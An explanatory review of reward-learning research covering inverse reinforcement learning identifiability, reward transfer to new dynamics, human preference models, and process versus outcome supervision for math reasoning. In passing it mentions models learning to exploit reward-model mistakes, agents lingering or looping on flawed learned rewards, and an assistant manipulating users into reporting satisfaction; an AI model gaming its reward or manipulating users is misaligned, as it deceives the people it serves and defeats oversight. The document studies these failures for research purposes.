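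The results about experts' behaviour also assume that the expert discounts exponentially, multiplying a reward's weight by the same fraction for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate (2025) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that *hyperbolic* discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), seems to fit people better.

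In their example, k is 1, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. In advance, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't contain enough information to find the correct optimal policy, even with unlimited data. So when people give the demonstrations, the ambiguity may be harmful even if the environment stays the same.

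## Does the learned reward hold in a new environment?

The environment often changes after a reward is learned. A developer may learn a reward in a simulator and then use it to train a robot for a real building, where doors stick and floors are slippery. The building has different *dynamics*, meaning the probabilities that each action leads to each next state. Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the simulator can lead to opposite behaviour in the building.

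Suppose a robot can push a trolley through a swing door. Half the time the trolley ends up in the corridor, and half the time at the top of the stairs. One reward gives 1 for either result, and another gives 4 for the corridor and −2 for the stairs. Both average 1, so we can't use demonstrations to tell them apart. If somebody then rehangs the door so that the trolley always goes to the stairs, the first reward still gives 1, but the second gives −2.

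| | Reward at x | Reward at y | Average in training | Average after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second reward | 4 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

If the robot can also leave the trolley alone for a reward of 0, both rewards favour pushing it in training, but only the first does after the change. If the second reward is the true one and the algorithm has learned the first, the robot will send every trolley to the top of the stairs.

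### How much the data leaves open

The two rewards differ by successor redistribution, which is harmless as long as the odds of each action's outcomes stay the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that it can do unlimited harm once those odds change. If we assign any number to each action whose odds have changed, some reward fits the expert's behaviour in training exactly as well as the true reward does and gives each of those actions its assigned number as its average reward in the new environment.

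The proof is short. Suppose the door now sends the trolley to x 49% of the time and to y 51% of the time, and we want the new average to be −100. The rewards for x and y have to satisfy two equations:

0.5x + 0.5y = 1

0.49x + 0.51y = −100

Two different sets of odds always give solvable equations, and here the solution is x = 5,051 and y = −5,049. The theorem covers demonstrations by perfect and noisy experts, and an overseer's exact predictions of expected return, because all of these depend on the reward only through a Q-function.

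The example also shows a limit of the theorem. A tiny change in the probabilities does great harm only if the rewards are enormous. If all rewards are between −10 and 10, moving 1% of the probability from x to y changes the average reward by at most 0.2. So an algorithm that prefers small rewards has some protection against small changes in the environment, but not against large ones such as a rehung door.

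Comparisons avoid much of the problem. For events that happen in training, they determine the reward except for, at most, potential shaping, and shaping a transition reward doesn't change which policies are optimal under any dynamics. But comparisons don't help with events that never happen in training. If the trolley could never fall down the stairs in the simulator, the judges never saw it fall, so the learned reward for a fall is a guess.

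### The argument for state rewards

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) argues that an algorithm should learn a state reward if the dynamics may change. The argument rests on a small example, adapted here to a lift. A robot on the ground floor can press button 1, which takes it to a floor with a charger, or button 2, which takes it to a flooded floor. After each visit it returns to the ground floor. The true reward is 1 on the charger floor and −1 on the flooded one.

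An action reward can give 1 for pressing button 1, −1 for pressing button 2 and 0 for returning. Without discounting, this equals the true reward plus a shaping term from a potential of 1 on the charger floor and −1 on the flooded floor, so it leads to the same behaviour. If an electrician then swaps the two buttons' wires, a robot with the state reward learns to press button 2, while a robot with the action reward keeps pressing button 1 forever and ends up on the flooded floor each time.

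Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. They state two theorems about such rewards.

The first theorem assumes that the true and learned rewards are both state rewards, and that the learned reward explains the expert's behaviour in training exactly. It also assumes that chains of links connect all the states, which rules out any shaping except by a constant. The learned reward then equals the true one plus a constant, so it is disentangled for all dynamics if the task never ends or always takes the same number of steps. In other tasks, the constant can make longer routes more rewarding.

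The second theorem is the converse, that any reward disentangled for all dynamics must be a state reward. This is right for action rewards, as the lift example shows, but too strong for transition rewards. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a state reward makes it depend on the next state but leaves the best policies unchanged under all dynamics. The theorem's proof uses only an action reward as its counterexample. In the lift example, a transition reward of 1 for arriving at the charger floor would still have worked after the rewiring. So the theorems show that a score for an action can depend on outdated assumptions about where the action leads, but not that only state rewards transfer.

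### The experiments of 2017

Fu and colleagues proposed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two programs against each other. The first learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. The second is the agent, which learns to produce steps that the first program classifies as the expert's. A new agent then trains in the changed environment, using only the reward part of the first program's score and leaving out the potential.

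These early experiments used small simulated tasks, but they tested transfer directly. The simplest experiment used random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, and a true reward of 1 for acting in one of the states. When the method learned a state reward, it recovered the true reward, and a new agent trained on it did as well as possible under new dynamics. When the method learned an action reward, it recovered a shaped advantage instead, and the agent trained on that did only slightly better than one that acted at random.

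In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the gap in the wall moved from the left to the right after the reward was learned. Only the state reward led new agents to the goal consistently. The action rewards encouraged them to take the old path, which was now blocked.

The third test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to run forwards. To test transfer, the experimenters shrank and disabled its two front legs.

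| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| The state reward from the adversarial method | 130.3 |
| A state reward from an older method that compares whole trajectories | −43.4 |
| The policy of an imitator trained on the healthy ant | −58.8 |

With the learned state reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. It still scored well under half of what it scored with the true reward.

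Restricting the reward to states also lowered performance on Half-Cheetah, a standard running task, when the environment stayed the same. The state version scored 891.9, while the action version scored 1,839.8, about the same as the expert. On another task, Swimmer, the two versions scored almost the same.

Fu and colleagues also describe a difficulty unrelated to the reward domain. A reward learned this way tends to fit the agent's latest behaviour and lose the guidance it gave earlier, so a new agent may be unable to learn from it. To reduce the problem, they kept examples of the agent's behaviour from the previous 20 rounds.

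### Objections to the assumptions

Cao and colleagues found that the condition on links isn't clear enough about what the actions have to do. If a robot's only action sends it to a random room, every room is linked to every other. But the robot never makes a choice, so watching it reveals nothing about its reward. Their version of the condition therefore also requires enough actions with different effects.

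The assumption about the true reward is more serious, because nobody can check it by looking at the learned reward. Later work on the method has kept it. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still gives the guarantee for true rewards that depend only on the state. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also leaves the assumption in place while it reworks the condition on the dynamics and examines which training algorithms suit the learned rewards.

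If the true reward includes the effort of an action or the breaking of a vase, a state reward can fit the behaviour in training for the wrong reason, as it did when the learner penalised the spot where the vase had stood. State rewards do well in tests where the true reward is a state reward, as in the 16-state experiment, but these tests don't measure how often people's goals depend only on states.

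### Learning from more than one environment

Defenders of richer rewards could collect more varied data without changing the reward's domain. In the trolley example, suppose the experts also work in a second building, where the door sends the trolley to x only a quarter of the time. The first reward still averages 1 there, but the second averages 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.5. An expert with the second reward would usually leave the trolley alone, so behaviour in the two buildings together distinguishes the rewards.

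Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are typically enough to identify an action reward. They consider two noisily rational experts who have the same reward but face different dynamics or have different discount rates. If the difference is rich enough, either the data determines the reward up to a constant or no action reward explains both experts. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the experts' two value functions contain 2,000 unknown numbers, and the observed behaviour supplies 10,000 equations.

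The expert at the door goes round the hall 80% of the time. The reward for entering the hall could be −1.61, if nothing good follows, or −3.41, if something good does. Observing a second expert with the same reward but a discount rate of 0 would distinguish the two. This expert ignores the future, so they would enter the hall 20% of the time under the first reward and only 4% under the second.

Cao and colleagues contrast their result with work by Amin and colleagues (2017), who showed that watching an expert in several suitably chosen environments determines a state reward up to its scale and a constant. State rewards therefore also benefit from varied data.

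If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated behaviour become large errors in the reward. The proof also assumes that the action reward is the same in both environments, which is false for the vase, because the average penalty depends on how often the action breaks it. Because there are many more equations than unknowns, the learner may at least detect that no single action reward fits. Learning a transition reward would solve this problem, but it requires enough environments to separate all the possible results of each action, and two buildings are not enough to separate ten results.

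Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learned action reward is guaranteed to transfer to new dynamics and new safety limits only if the learner has identified the true reward up to a constant. A noisy expert's behaviour in a single environment identifies the reward only up to shaping, which is not enough to guarantee transfer.

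Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that a learned reward may not transfer if the expert was obeying a safety limit that the learner didn't know about. Suppose an expert must break no more than one vase in a hundred trips. The expert behaves as if each breakage carried a penalty, and a learner that doesn't know about the limit will treat the penalty as part of the reward. In a building with hardly any vases, the limit no longer affects the best route, but the learned reward still includes the old penalty.

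### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing rewards number by number is misleading, because shaping can change every number without changing the task. Several researchers have therefore designed distances that ignore such differences. *EPIC*, by Gleave and colleagues (2021), first converts each reward to a standard form, so that rewards differing only by shaping have the same standard form. It then measures how closely the standard forms correlate, which also removes the effect of scale.

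EPIC doesn't use the environment's dynamics, so its averages can include impossible transitions, such as a robot passing through a wall. A learned reward has not been trained on these transitions, and its values for them are arbitrary. EPIC may therefore measure a large distance between two rewards that agree on everything that can happen. *DARD*, a later distance, uses a model of the dynamics to focus on transitions that are close to possible.

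*STARC* distances also depend on the dynamics and ignore successor redistribution. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically, and reversing the ranking gives a distance of 1. If the robot's only choice is whether to push the trolley, the distance between the two trolley rewards is 0 before somebody rehangs the door and 1 afterwards.

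Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the dynamics, however small, some of the rewards that fit an expert's behaviour in training are as far apart as the scale allows in the new environment. A small distance between two rewards therefore shows that they are similar only in the environment where somebody measured it. Ignoring impossible transitions makes sense in that environment, but a transition that was impossible in the simulator may be common in the building.

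### When the discount rate is wrong

A change in the discount rate can do as much damage as a change in the dynamics. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through room M, for a reward of 0, or through room N, for a reward of 1 on arrival. If γ = 0.9 and M has a potential of 1,000, the step into M earns 900 and the step out of it earns −1,000.

| Discount rate in use | Return through M | Return through N |
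|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.89 | 900 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 10 | 0.89 |

At 0.9 the potential cancels and N is better. At 0.89 a hundredth of the potential remains, enough to make M look far better. Skalse and Abate prove that no small change of this kind is safe in general, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

The learner can also be wrong about the expert's discount rate from the start. Suppose a gardener can pick a pear now for a reward of 1, or wait a week for a riper one with a reward of 1.5. The gardener's weekly discount rate is 0.5, so waiting is worth 0.75 and the gardener picks the pear now. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.9 concludes that the reward for the riper pear is less than about 1.11. An agent with a rate of 0.9 that trains on this learned reward will never wait, but it should, because waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.5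 = 1.35 under the true reward.

Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard models of experts, even a tiny mistake about the discount rate or the dynamics rules out any guarantee of an error below 0.5 on their scale. They find the result about discounting surprising, because researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to establish which rate produced a given policy. If people discount hyperbolically, no single rate is correct.

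These are worst cases, and the one in the table needs a potential a thousand times larger than the reward for the task. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards can help. For example, if the learner considers only rewards that are nonzero on a single transition, no two of them differ by shaping. But the real reward has to meet the restriction too. A narrow domain also doesn't fix a wrong discount rate, since having a pear and having a ripe pear are both states.

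### What experiment would settle it

The theorems establish what can go wrong, and the 2017 experiments show state rewards doing well on tasks that suited them. The missing evidence is how ordinary learning algorithms behave when the true reward is of each kind. An experiment could get it by crossing four factors:

- the true reward, which could depend on states, actions or transitions
- the domain of the learned reward, with the same three options
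- the data, which could be demonstrations or comparisons of fragments, from one environment or several
- the size of the change in the dynamics or the discount rate, from slight to drastic.

For each combination, the experimenters would train a new agent on the learned reward in the changed environment and score it on the true reward. They would also need to train an agent directly on the true reward, as Fu and colleagues did, to tell whether a low score came from a bad learned reward or a harder task.

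If state rewards still did best when the true reward depended on actions or transitions, that would support a narrow domain much more strongly than the theorems do. If transition rewards did as well once the data included comparisons or a few varied environments, designers would do better to improve the data than to restrict the domain. The second result seems more likely for large changes in the environment, because a state reward can't distinguish breaking a vase from finding one broken unless the state records the difference. For slight changes and small amounts of data, state rewards might well do better even when the true reward depends on more than the state, because they have fewer parameters to estimate.

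An experiment with a programmed true reward would leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is that nobody knows what form people's real goals take. In a second stage, researchers could learn rewards from human judgements in one environment, train agents on them in another, and ask new judges which agent behaved better there.

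## Do people's judgements report reward or progress?

A judge who says that one agent behaved better than another may mean that it achieved more or that it made better decisions. Algorithms that learn from comparisons usually assume that people add up what each agent achieved.

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the shelf, with no discounting. The value of a position is then minus its distance from the shelf. A judge compares two clips of two steps each. In the "near" clip, the robot starts 3 steps from the shelf, takes a step away and then returns to where it started. In the "far" clip, it starts 9 steps from the shelf and walks straight towards it.

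Three models predict the judge's choice. Each gives a clip a score and puts the difference between the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula:

- The *partial-return model* uses the rewards in the clip, the sum of r(sₜ, aₜ).
- The *regret model* uses the sum of the advantages A\*(sₜ, aₜ) under the best policy. Regret is this sum with its sign reversed.
- The *bootstrapped-return model* uses the sum of r(sₜ, aₜ) plus V(s_T), the return that the judge expects after the clip's last state, s_T.

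| Model | Score of the near clip | Score of the far clip | Chance of choosing the far clip (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Regret | −2 | 0 | 88% |
| Bootstrapped return | −2 − 3 = −5 | −2 − 7 = −9 | 2% |

The step away has an advantage of −2, because the robot wastes that step and another to get back. When nothing is random, the advantages in a clip add up to its rewards plus V\*(s_T) − V\*(s₀), where V\* is the value under the best policy. A clip therefore scores higher under the regret model when the robot improves its position, and under the bootstrapped-return model when it ends up in a good one. All three models agree if both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends, so the dispute is about clips that show only part of a task.

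Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* because the partial-return model makes some odd predictions. For instance, it predicts that people will prefer a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet to a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. It also predicts that they will favour buying a lottery ticket if the ticket happens to win. The regret model ignores luck, so it counts buying the ticket as a bad decision whether or not it wins.

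### What each kind of judgement can reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by a regret-based judge always identify the best policies. Clips that contain only optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the clips the judge ranks highest show which actions are best. They also describe three settings in which a partial-return judge's comparisons may not identify the best policies.

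One case is when the judge never makes mistakes. In the earlier example of a robot that can carry a box or send it down a chute, a perfect judge of results ranks the results, but the ranking doesn't show whether the chute is worth the risk. If the chute is better on average, a perfect regret-based judge prefers it even in a clip where the robot loses the box.

Another case is when the agent's choices affect how long the task lasts. Adding a constant to every step's reward can then change the best policy, as it did with the delivery robot's two routes, without changing any choice between equally long clips.

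The last case is when each clip is a single step, as when people compare chatbot answers. The discount rate then has no effect on the partial return, so we can't infer from people's choices how much the future matters. Someone who judges by regret has already taken the future into account.

These proofs give the regret-based judge a lot of knowledge, since nobody can measure regret without knowing the best policy.

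### What 50 people chose

To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move usually cost 1 or 2. They taught these rules to 143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After dropping anyone who failed a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

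The table shows how well each model predicted choices it was not fitted to. The last column shows the error as the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to a person's actual choice.

| Model | Prediction error (log loss) | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Rewards, start value and end value, with fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

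The fitted weights are more informative than the small differences in accuracy. With the weight on rewards set to 1, the weight on the end value was 0.94 and the weight on the start value was −0.53. Under the partial-return model both would be 0, under the regret model they would be 1 and −1, and under the bootstrapped-return model they would be 1 and 0. So these people cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the rewards it collected on the way, and they adjusted for its starting position about half as much as the regret model predicts.

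The regret model also needed fewer preferences to produce a good reward. With large samples, both models led to near-optimal driving, but the partial-return model did so only after the researchers collected a second batch of comparisons designed to help it. With the first batch alone, its policies did worse than driving at random.

This is decent evidence against pure partial return, at least in a small game whose rules people had just learned. The researchers chose many pairs on which the models' predictions differ, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary data. The game had no randomness, so the results don't show whether people forgive bad luck.

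### When mistaking advantage for reward is harmless

If people judge decisions, an algorithm that assumes they add up rewards will learn something close to the advantage function and use it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines how much harm this does.

Mistaking the exact advantage function for a reward does no harm, because using it as the reward is potential shaping with V\* as the potential. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less. The mistake can even help, because the agent finds out at once whether a step was good. In the experiments, agents learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward.

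The danger comes from errors in the learned function, especially an undetected constant added to every score. In the delivery example, a step towards the shelf has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. Suppose the algorithm learns 1.5 and −0.5 instead. Stepping away and back now earns 1 point, so an agent that maximises its total score will pace back and forth forever, while one that takes the highest-scoring action at each step will still walk to the shelf.

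Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small gridworlds, with simulated judges. They predicted that an agent trained on the learned scores would never finish the task if any loop had a positive total score, and would always finish if every loop had a negative one. In 75 runs, maximising the total score performed differently from taking the highest-scoring action, and they had correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, moved the best score in each state closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem.

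They also suggest a new interpretation of chatbot training. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next answer, even though conversations go on for many turns. If the score is a reward, this training ignores the rest of the conversation. But if labellers prefer answers that take the conversation in a good direction, the score is closer to an advantage, so maximising it one answer at a time makes sense and ordinary RLHF looks a lot like training on approval.

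### When the judge is wrong about the world

An advantage depends on what the judge thinks will happen next, and the judge may be wrong. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right but wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. The person therefore prefers clips in which the robot goes left.

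An algorithm that uses the regret model and knows the real layout will conclude that the person likes the left side for its own sake. With the bootstrapped-return model, the algorithm instead learns two functions, a reward r for what the person wants and a value V for what they expect. The person's mistaken belief shows up as a high V on the left. The algorithm can then discard V and plan with r and the real layout.

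Clips that end in the same state have the same V(s_T), so only their rewards can explain the choice between them. This makes it possible to separate the two functions using the data. Marklund and Van Roy prove that r matches the person's goals under two main assumptions. Some reward must express the person's preferences between complete futures, and the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. The result holds even if the imagined future is completely wrong.

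They tested the method on a 25-square grid with two simulated judges, one of whom held the mistaken belief. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both. But to get the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, it needed about 15,000 comparisons, more than eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected from people. Showing only pairs that ended in the same state made learning faster.

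The method also works if people judge by partial return, since it can set V to 0 everywhere. Like the other two methods, it fails if people judge by regret and have false beliefs. This failure could matter in practice, because the people in the delivery game made some allowance for the van's starting position. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state, but they have not tested their model on human choices.

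### Means that become ends

Most algorithms don't learn a separate V, so the judge's expectations end up in the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how severe this problem can be. In its setting, people judge by bootstrapped return, but the algorithm fits a state reward as if they judged by partial return. If people compare single steps from the same starting state, they choose according to the value of the state each step leads to. With unlimited data of this kind, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

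Their main example has three states, which can be pictured as the foot of a ladder, the ladder and a prize. Each attempt to get from the foot onto the ladder has a 1% chance of success. Each step spent on the ladder gives a reward of −1, and the agent can either stay there or move on to the prize, which gives a reward of 20. After the prize, the agent returns to the foot. The best policy is to keep trying for the prize, which gives an average reward of about 0.19 per step.

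Suppose the learned reward for the ladder is 1 instead of −1 because judges like to see the agent there. Staying on the ladder then earns 1 per step, while going for the prize earns only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays on the ladder forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed share of value into the reward, however small, has this effect if the prize is large enough and hard enough to reach again. The theorem covers only this example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent rarely reaches the real goal and can easily linger at a promising stage on the way. They point to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder to get a key, and agents trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung.

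An advantage would not have this effect. The agent's prospects don't improve while it stays on the ladder, so each step there has an advantage of about −1.19, which combines the penalty of 1 with the 0.19 it could have been earning. An action reward can express this advantage, but a state reward can't, because it gives the same score for staying on the ladder and for leaving it. This makes the state reward, which has the narrower domain, more dangerous here.

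### Scoring steps by progress

The same distinction matters for judging the steps of a language model's solution. A developer can estimate a step's Q-value by letting some policy μ finish the solution many times and counting how often it gets the right answer. The advantage is how much the step changes μ's chance of success.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantages of any policy μ are a sound reward for steps. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, and let V^μ be the value function of μ. For one step,

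A^μ(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + average of V^μ(sₜ₊₁) − V^μ(sₜ)

If we add up these advantages while the agent follows π, all the values after the start cancel:

expected sum of A^μ = expected sum of r − V^μ(s₀) = J(π) − J(μ)

Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest true reward, even if μ is a poor policy. The advantage is the true reward with potential shaping, using V^μ as the potential and averaging over the next states.

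Q-values lack the minus term, so adding them up counts the same expected future reward again at every step. Suppose a model can solve a problem by calculation, which works 60% of the time, or by a substitution, which works 90% of the time if the model finishes it well. The policy μ is a weaker model that always chooses calculation and would complete the substitution only 20% of the time if it tried.

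| | Calculation | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Q-values of the two steps | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 |
| Advantages of the two steps | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.4 + 0.7 = 0.3 |

Training on the Q-values favours calculation, the worse method, while training on the advantages favours substitution by the correct margin of 0.3. Jia and colleagues prove that the loss from using Q-values can be at least a third of the maximum possible reward. Advantages also have to be estimated, and the guarantee weakens as the estimates get worse and the solutions get longer.

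*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea by training a model to predict advantages under a chosen policy μ and using the predictions as step rewards. In theory, the choice of μ doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change which steps get credit. The next table gives the advantages of the two steps for three choices of μ.

| Policy μ | Calculation | Substitution |
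|---|---|---|
| Never succeeds | 0, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.9 |
| The weaker model | 0, then 0 | −0.4, then 0.7 |
| The best possible solver | −0.3, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

Substitution always scores 0.3 more in total than calculation. If μ never succeeds, all the credit comes from the final answer, so the step rewards add nothing to outcome supervision. The weaker model does give feedback on the opening step, but it penalises the better method there because the model can't complete that method. An agent that adds up the scores can still learn to use substitution, but one trained only on its next score would choose calculation. With the best possible solver as μ, the opening step's score alone shows which method is better, but a developer who had that solver would have little need to train another.

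## Does judging steps teach better than judging results?

Nobody has a perfect solver to score each step, so developers choose between imperfect step labels and grades for final answers. Two early experiments compared these options on math problems and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on about 7,000 grade-school word problems. One version learned from final answers by writing many solutions to each problem and training on those that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate full solutions written by people. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions to a new problem, and either a vote or a reward model picked one.

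The researchers counted wrong answers and also measured *trace error*, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one step that human raters judged wrong.

| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
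| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With voting, the two versions got about the same number of answers right. Learning from final answers took far less human input (at most four tokens per problem, against hundreds), but more of that version's right answers came from faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man uses 6 face masks a day and the model has to work out how many he uses in 2 days. It wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right answer.

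The trace errors are noisy because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The order of the voting figures is the same whether a mistake counts only when both raters saw it (7.9% and 4.8%) or when at least one did (31.7% and 18.0%).

A bigger problem is that the "process" version in this comparison learned by imitation, so its advantage may have little to do with judging steps. The last two rows of the table are a cleaner test because they differ only in the reward model, and the gap between them is less than one percentage point on both measures. The process reward model in those rows was trained on fewer than 10,000 step labels.

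The outcome reward model also judged steps fairly well. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They doubt that the finding carries over to tasks where bad behaviour improves the result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

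### Harder problems and 800,000 step labels

The following year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using a stronger model, GPT-4, and a harder set of problems, MATH. Their labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. The process reward model scored each solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step was correct.

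For each of 500 test problems, each reward model picked the solution it scored highest out of many. The process reward model's picks were right 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote among the solutions, and it fell further behind the process reward model as the number of solutions grew.

A more careful judge should have a greater advantage when there are many solutions to choose from. If 10 of 1,000 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 1% of the incorrect ones will accept about 10 of them, as many as there are correct ones. A judge that accepts 0.1% of the incorrect ones will accept about one.

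The result also held on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each question. The process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and voting 61.3%. On the calculus exam, the outcome reward model scored 68.9%, well below voting at 80.0%.

The two reward models were trained on different data, though. The outcome model's training set was a random sample of solutions, more than ten times as large as the process model's set. The step labels came mostly from wrong solutions that an earlier process reward model had rated highly. Lightman and colleagues estimate that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

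For a fairer test, they trained small reward models on identical solutions and let the large process reward model stand in for the human labellers. They compared three kinds of label:

- a mark for each step from the large model
- one mark for the whole solution from the large model
- one mark for the whole solution from checking its final answer.

Reward models trained on step marks did best at every amount of data, and those trained on final-answer checks did worst. The two outcome baselines differ on solutions like the one that crosses out the 6s in 16/64, which the final-answer check accepts but the large model can reject because of the invalid step. Lightman and colleagues consider the large model's judgment the more relevant baseline, because they think wrong reasoning leads to the right answer unusually often in MATH, but they invite readers to decide for themselves.

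Both baselines seem useful. Comparing step marks with the large model's verdict isolates the value of knowing *where* a mistake is. But that verdict requires a good step judge, so the answer check is the better guide to what outcome supervision achieves by itself. Step marks beat both baselines, so the choice of baseline affects only the size of their advantage.

Lightman and colleagues also explain why the 2022 experiment found so little difference. They found that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the earlier team had only a small amount of process supervision.

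The work needed to label solutions matters too. MATH has an answer key, so a program can grade final answers with almost no human work. Without a key, somebody has to read the solution to grade it. Lightman and colleagues point out that checking whether it is correct then amounts to looking for its first mistake, so labelling steps would take little extra work. However, their labellers could see the correct final answers, so the experiment doesn't show how good step labels are when nobody knows the answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* also cautioned that nobody knew how far the findings would apply beyond mathematics.

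### Choosing answers is different from training

Lightman and colleagues deliberately never used their reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result is about choosing among a fixed model's solutions, and a reward model that does this well may still work poorly in training. Training changes the model to suit the reward model, and it soon writes solutions unlike those the reward model was trained on. It may also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

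Uesato and colleagues did use their reward models for training, starting from the model that imitates human solutions. With the outcome reward model, they generated 96 full solutions to each problem and trained on the highest-scoring one. With the process reward model, they generated 96 candidates for each step and kept the highest-scoring one before moving on to the next step. The table shows the share of wrong final answers.

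| Further training | One answer, no selection | Best of 96, picked with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 14.1% |
| Right final answers | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 31.2% | 12.7% |
| Process reward model | 34.4% | 12.9% |

Selection reduced errors far more than any of the training did. The process reward model was no better for training than the outcome reward model, and without selection it was clearly worse. This is weak evidence against step labels, because there were so few of them and the two training procedures differed. But it shows that we can learn little about training from the 78.2% from 2023. DeepSeek's own attempts with process reward models failed, and it later got much larger gains by training on final answers alone.

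### What totals can teach about steps

Perhaps outcome labels contain nearly all the information needed, but extracting it is difficult. Jia and colleagues, whose result about advantages appeared in the previous section, also prove a theorem that gives this idea some support.

Suppose a developer has a log of n trajectories, each with its total reward but no rewards for single steps. An algorithm goes through a list of possible step rewards and picks the one whose sums best match the recorded totals, by least squares. The developer then uses this fitted reward to predict the return of some new policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ,

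|predicted return − true return| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √( C log(|R|/δ) / n )

The symbols mean the following:

- H is the number of steps in a trajectory.
- |R| is the number of step rewards on the list, which must include the true one.
- δ is the risk, chosen in advance, that the bound fails.
- C measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often π takes that action in that state and how often the policy that produced the log did.

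Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories. If the task is twice as long, keeping the error the same takes eight times as many, provided C doesn't change.

Coverage is the crucial part. Suppose a robot on a 20-stage production line picks one of two tools at each stage. The logged robot picked at random, and the new policy always picks the left-hand tool. If the state records only the current stage, the new policy makes each of its choices twice as often as the old one did, so C = 2. But it produces its full sequence of 20 choices about a million times as often (2²⁰). Earlier analyses tended to depend on the second number, which made outcome supervision look hopeless for long tasks. Jia and colleagues show that the analysis can depend on the first number instead.

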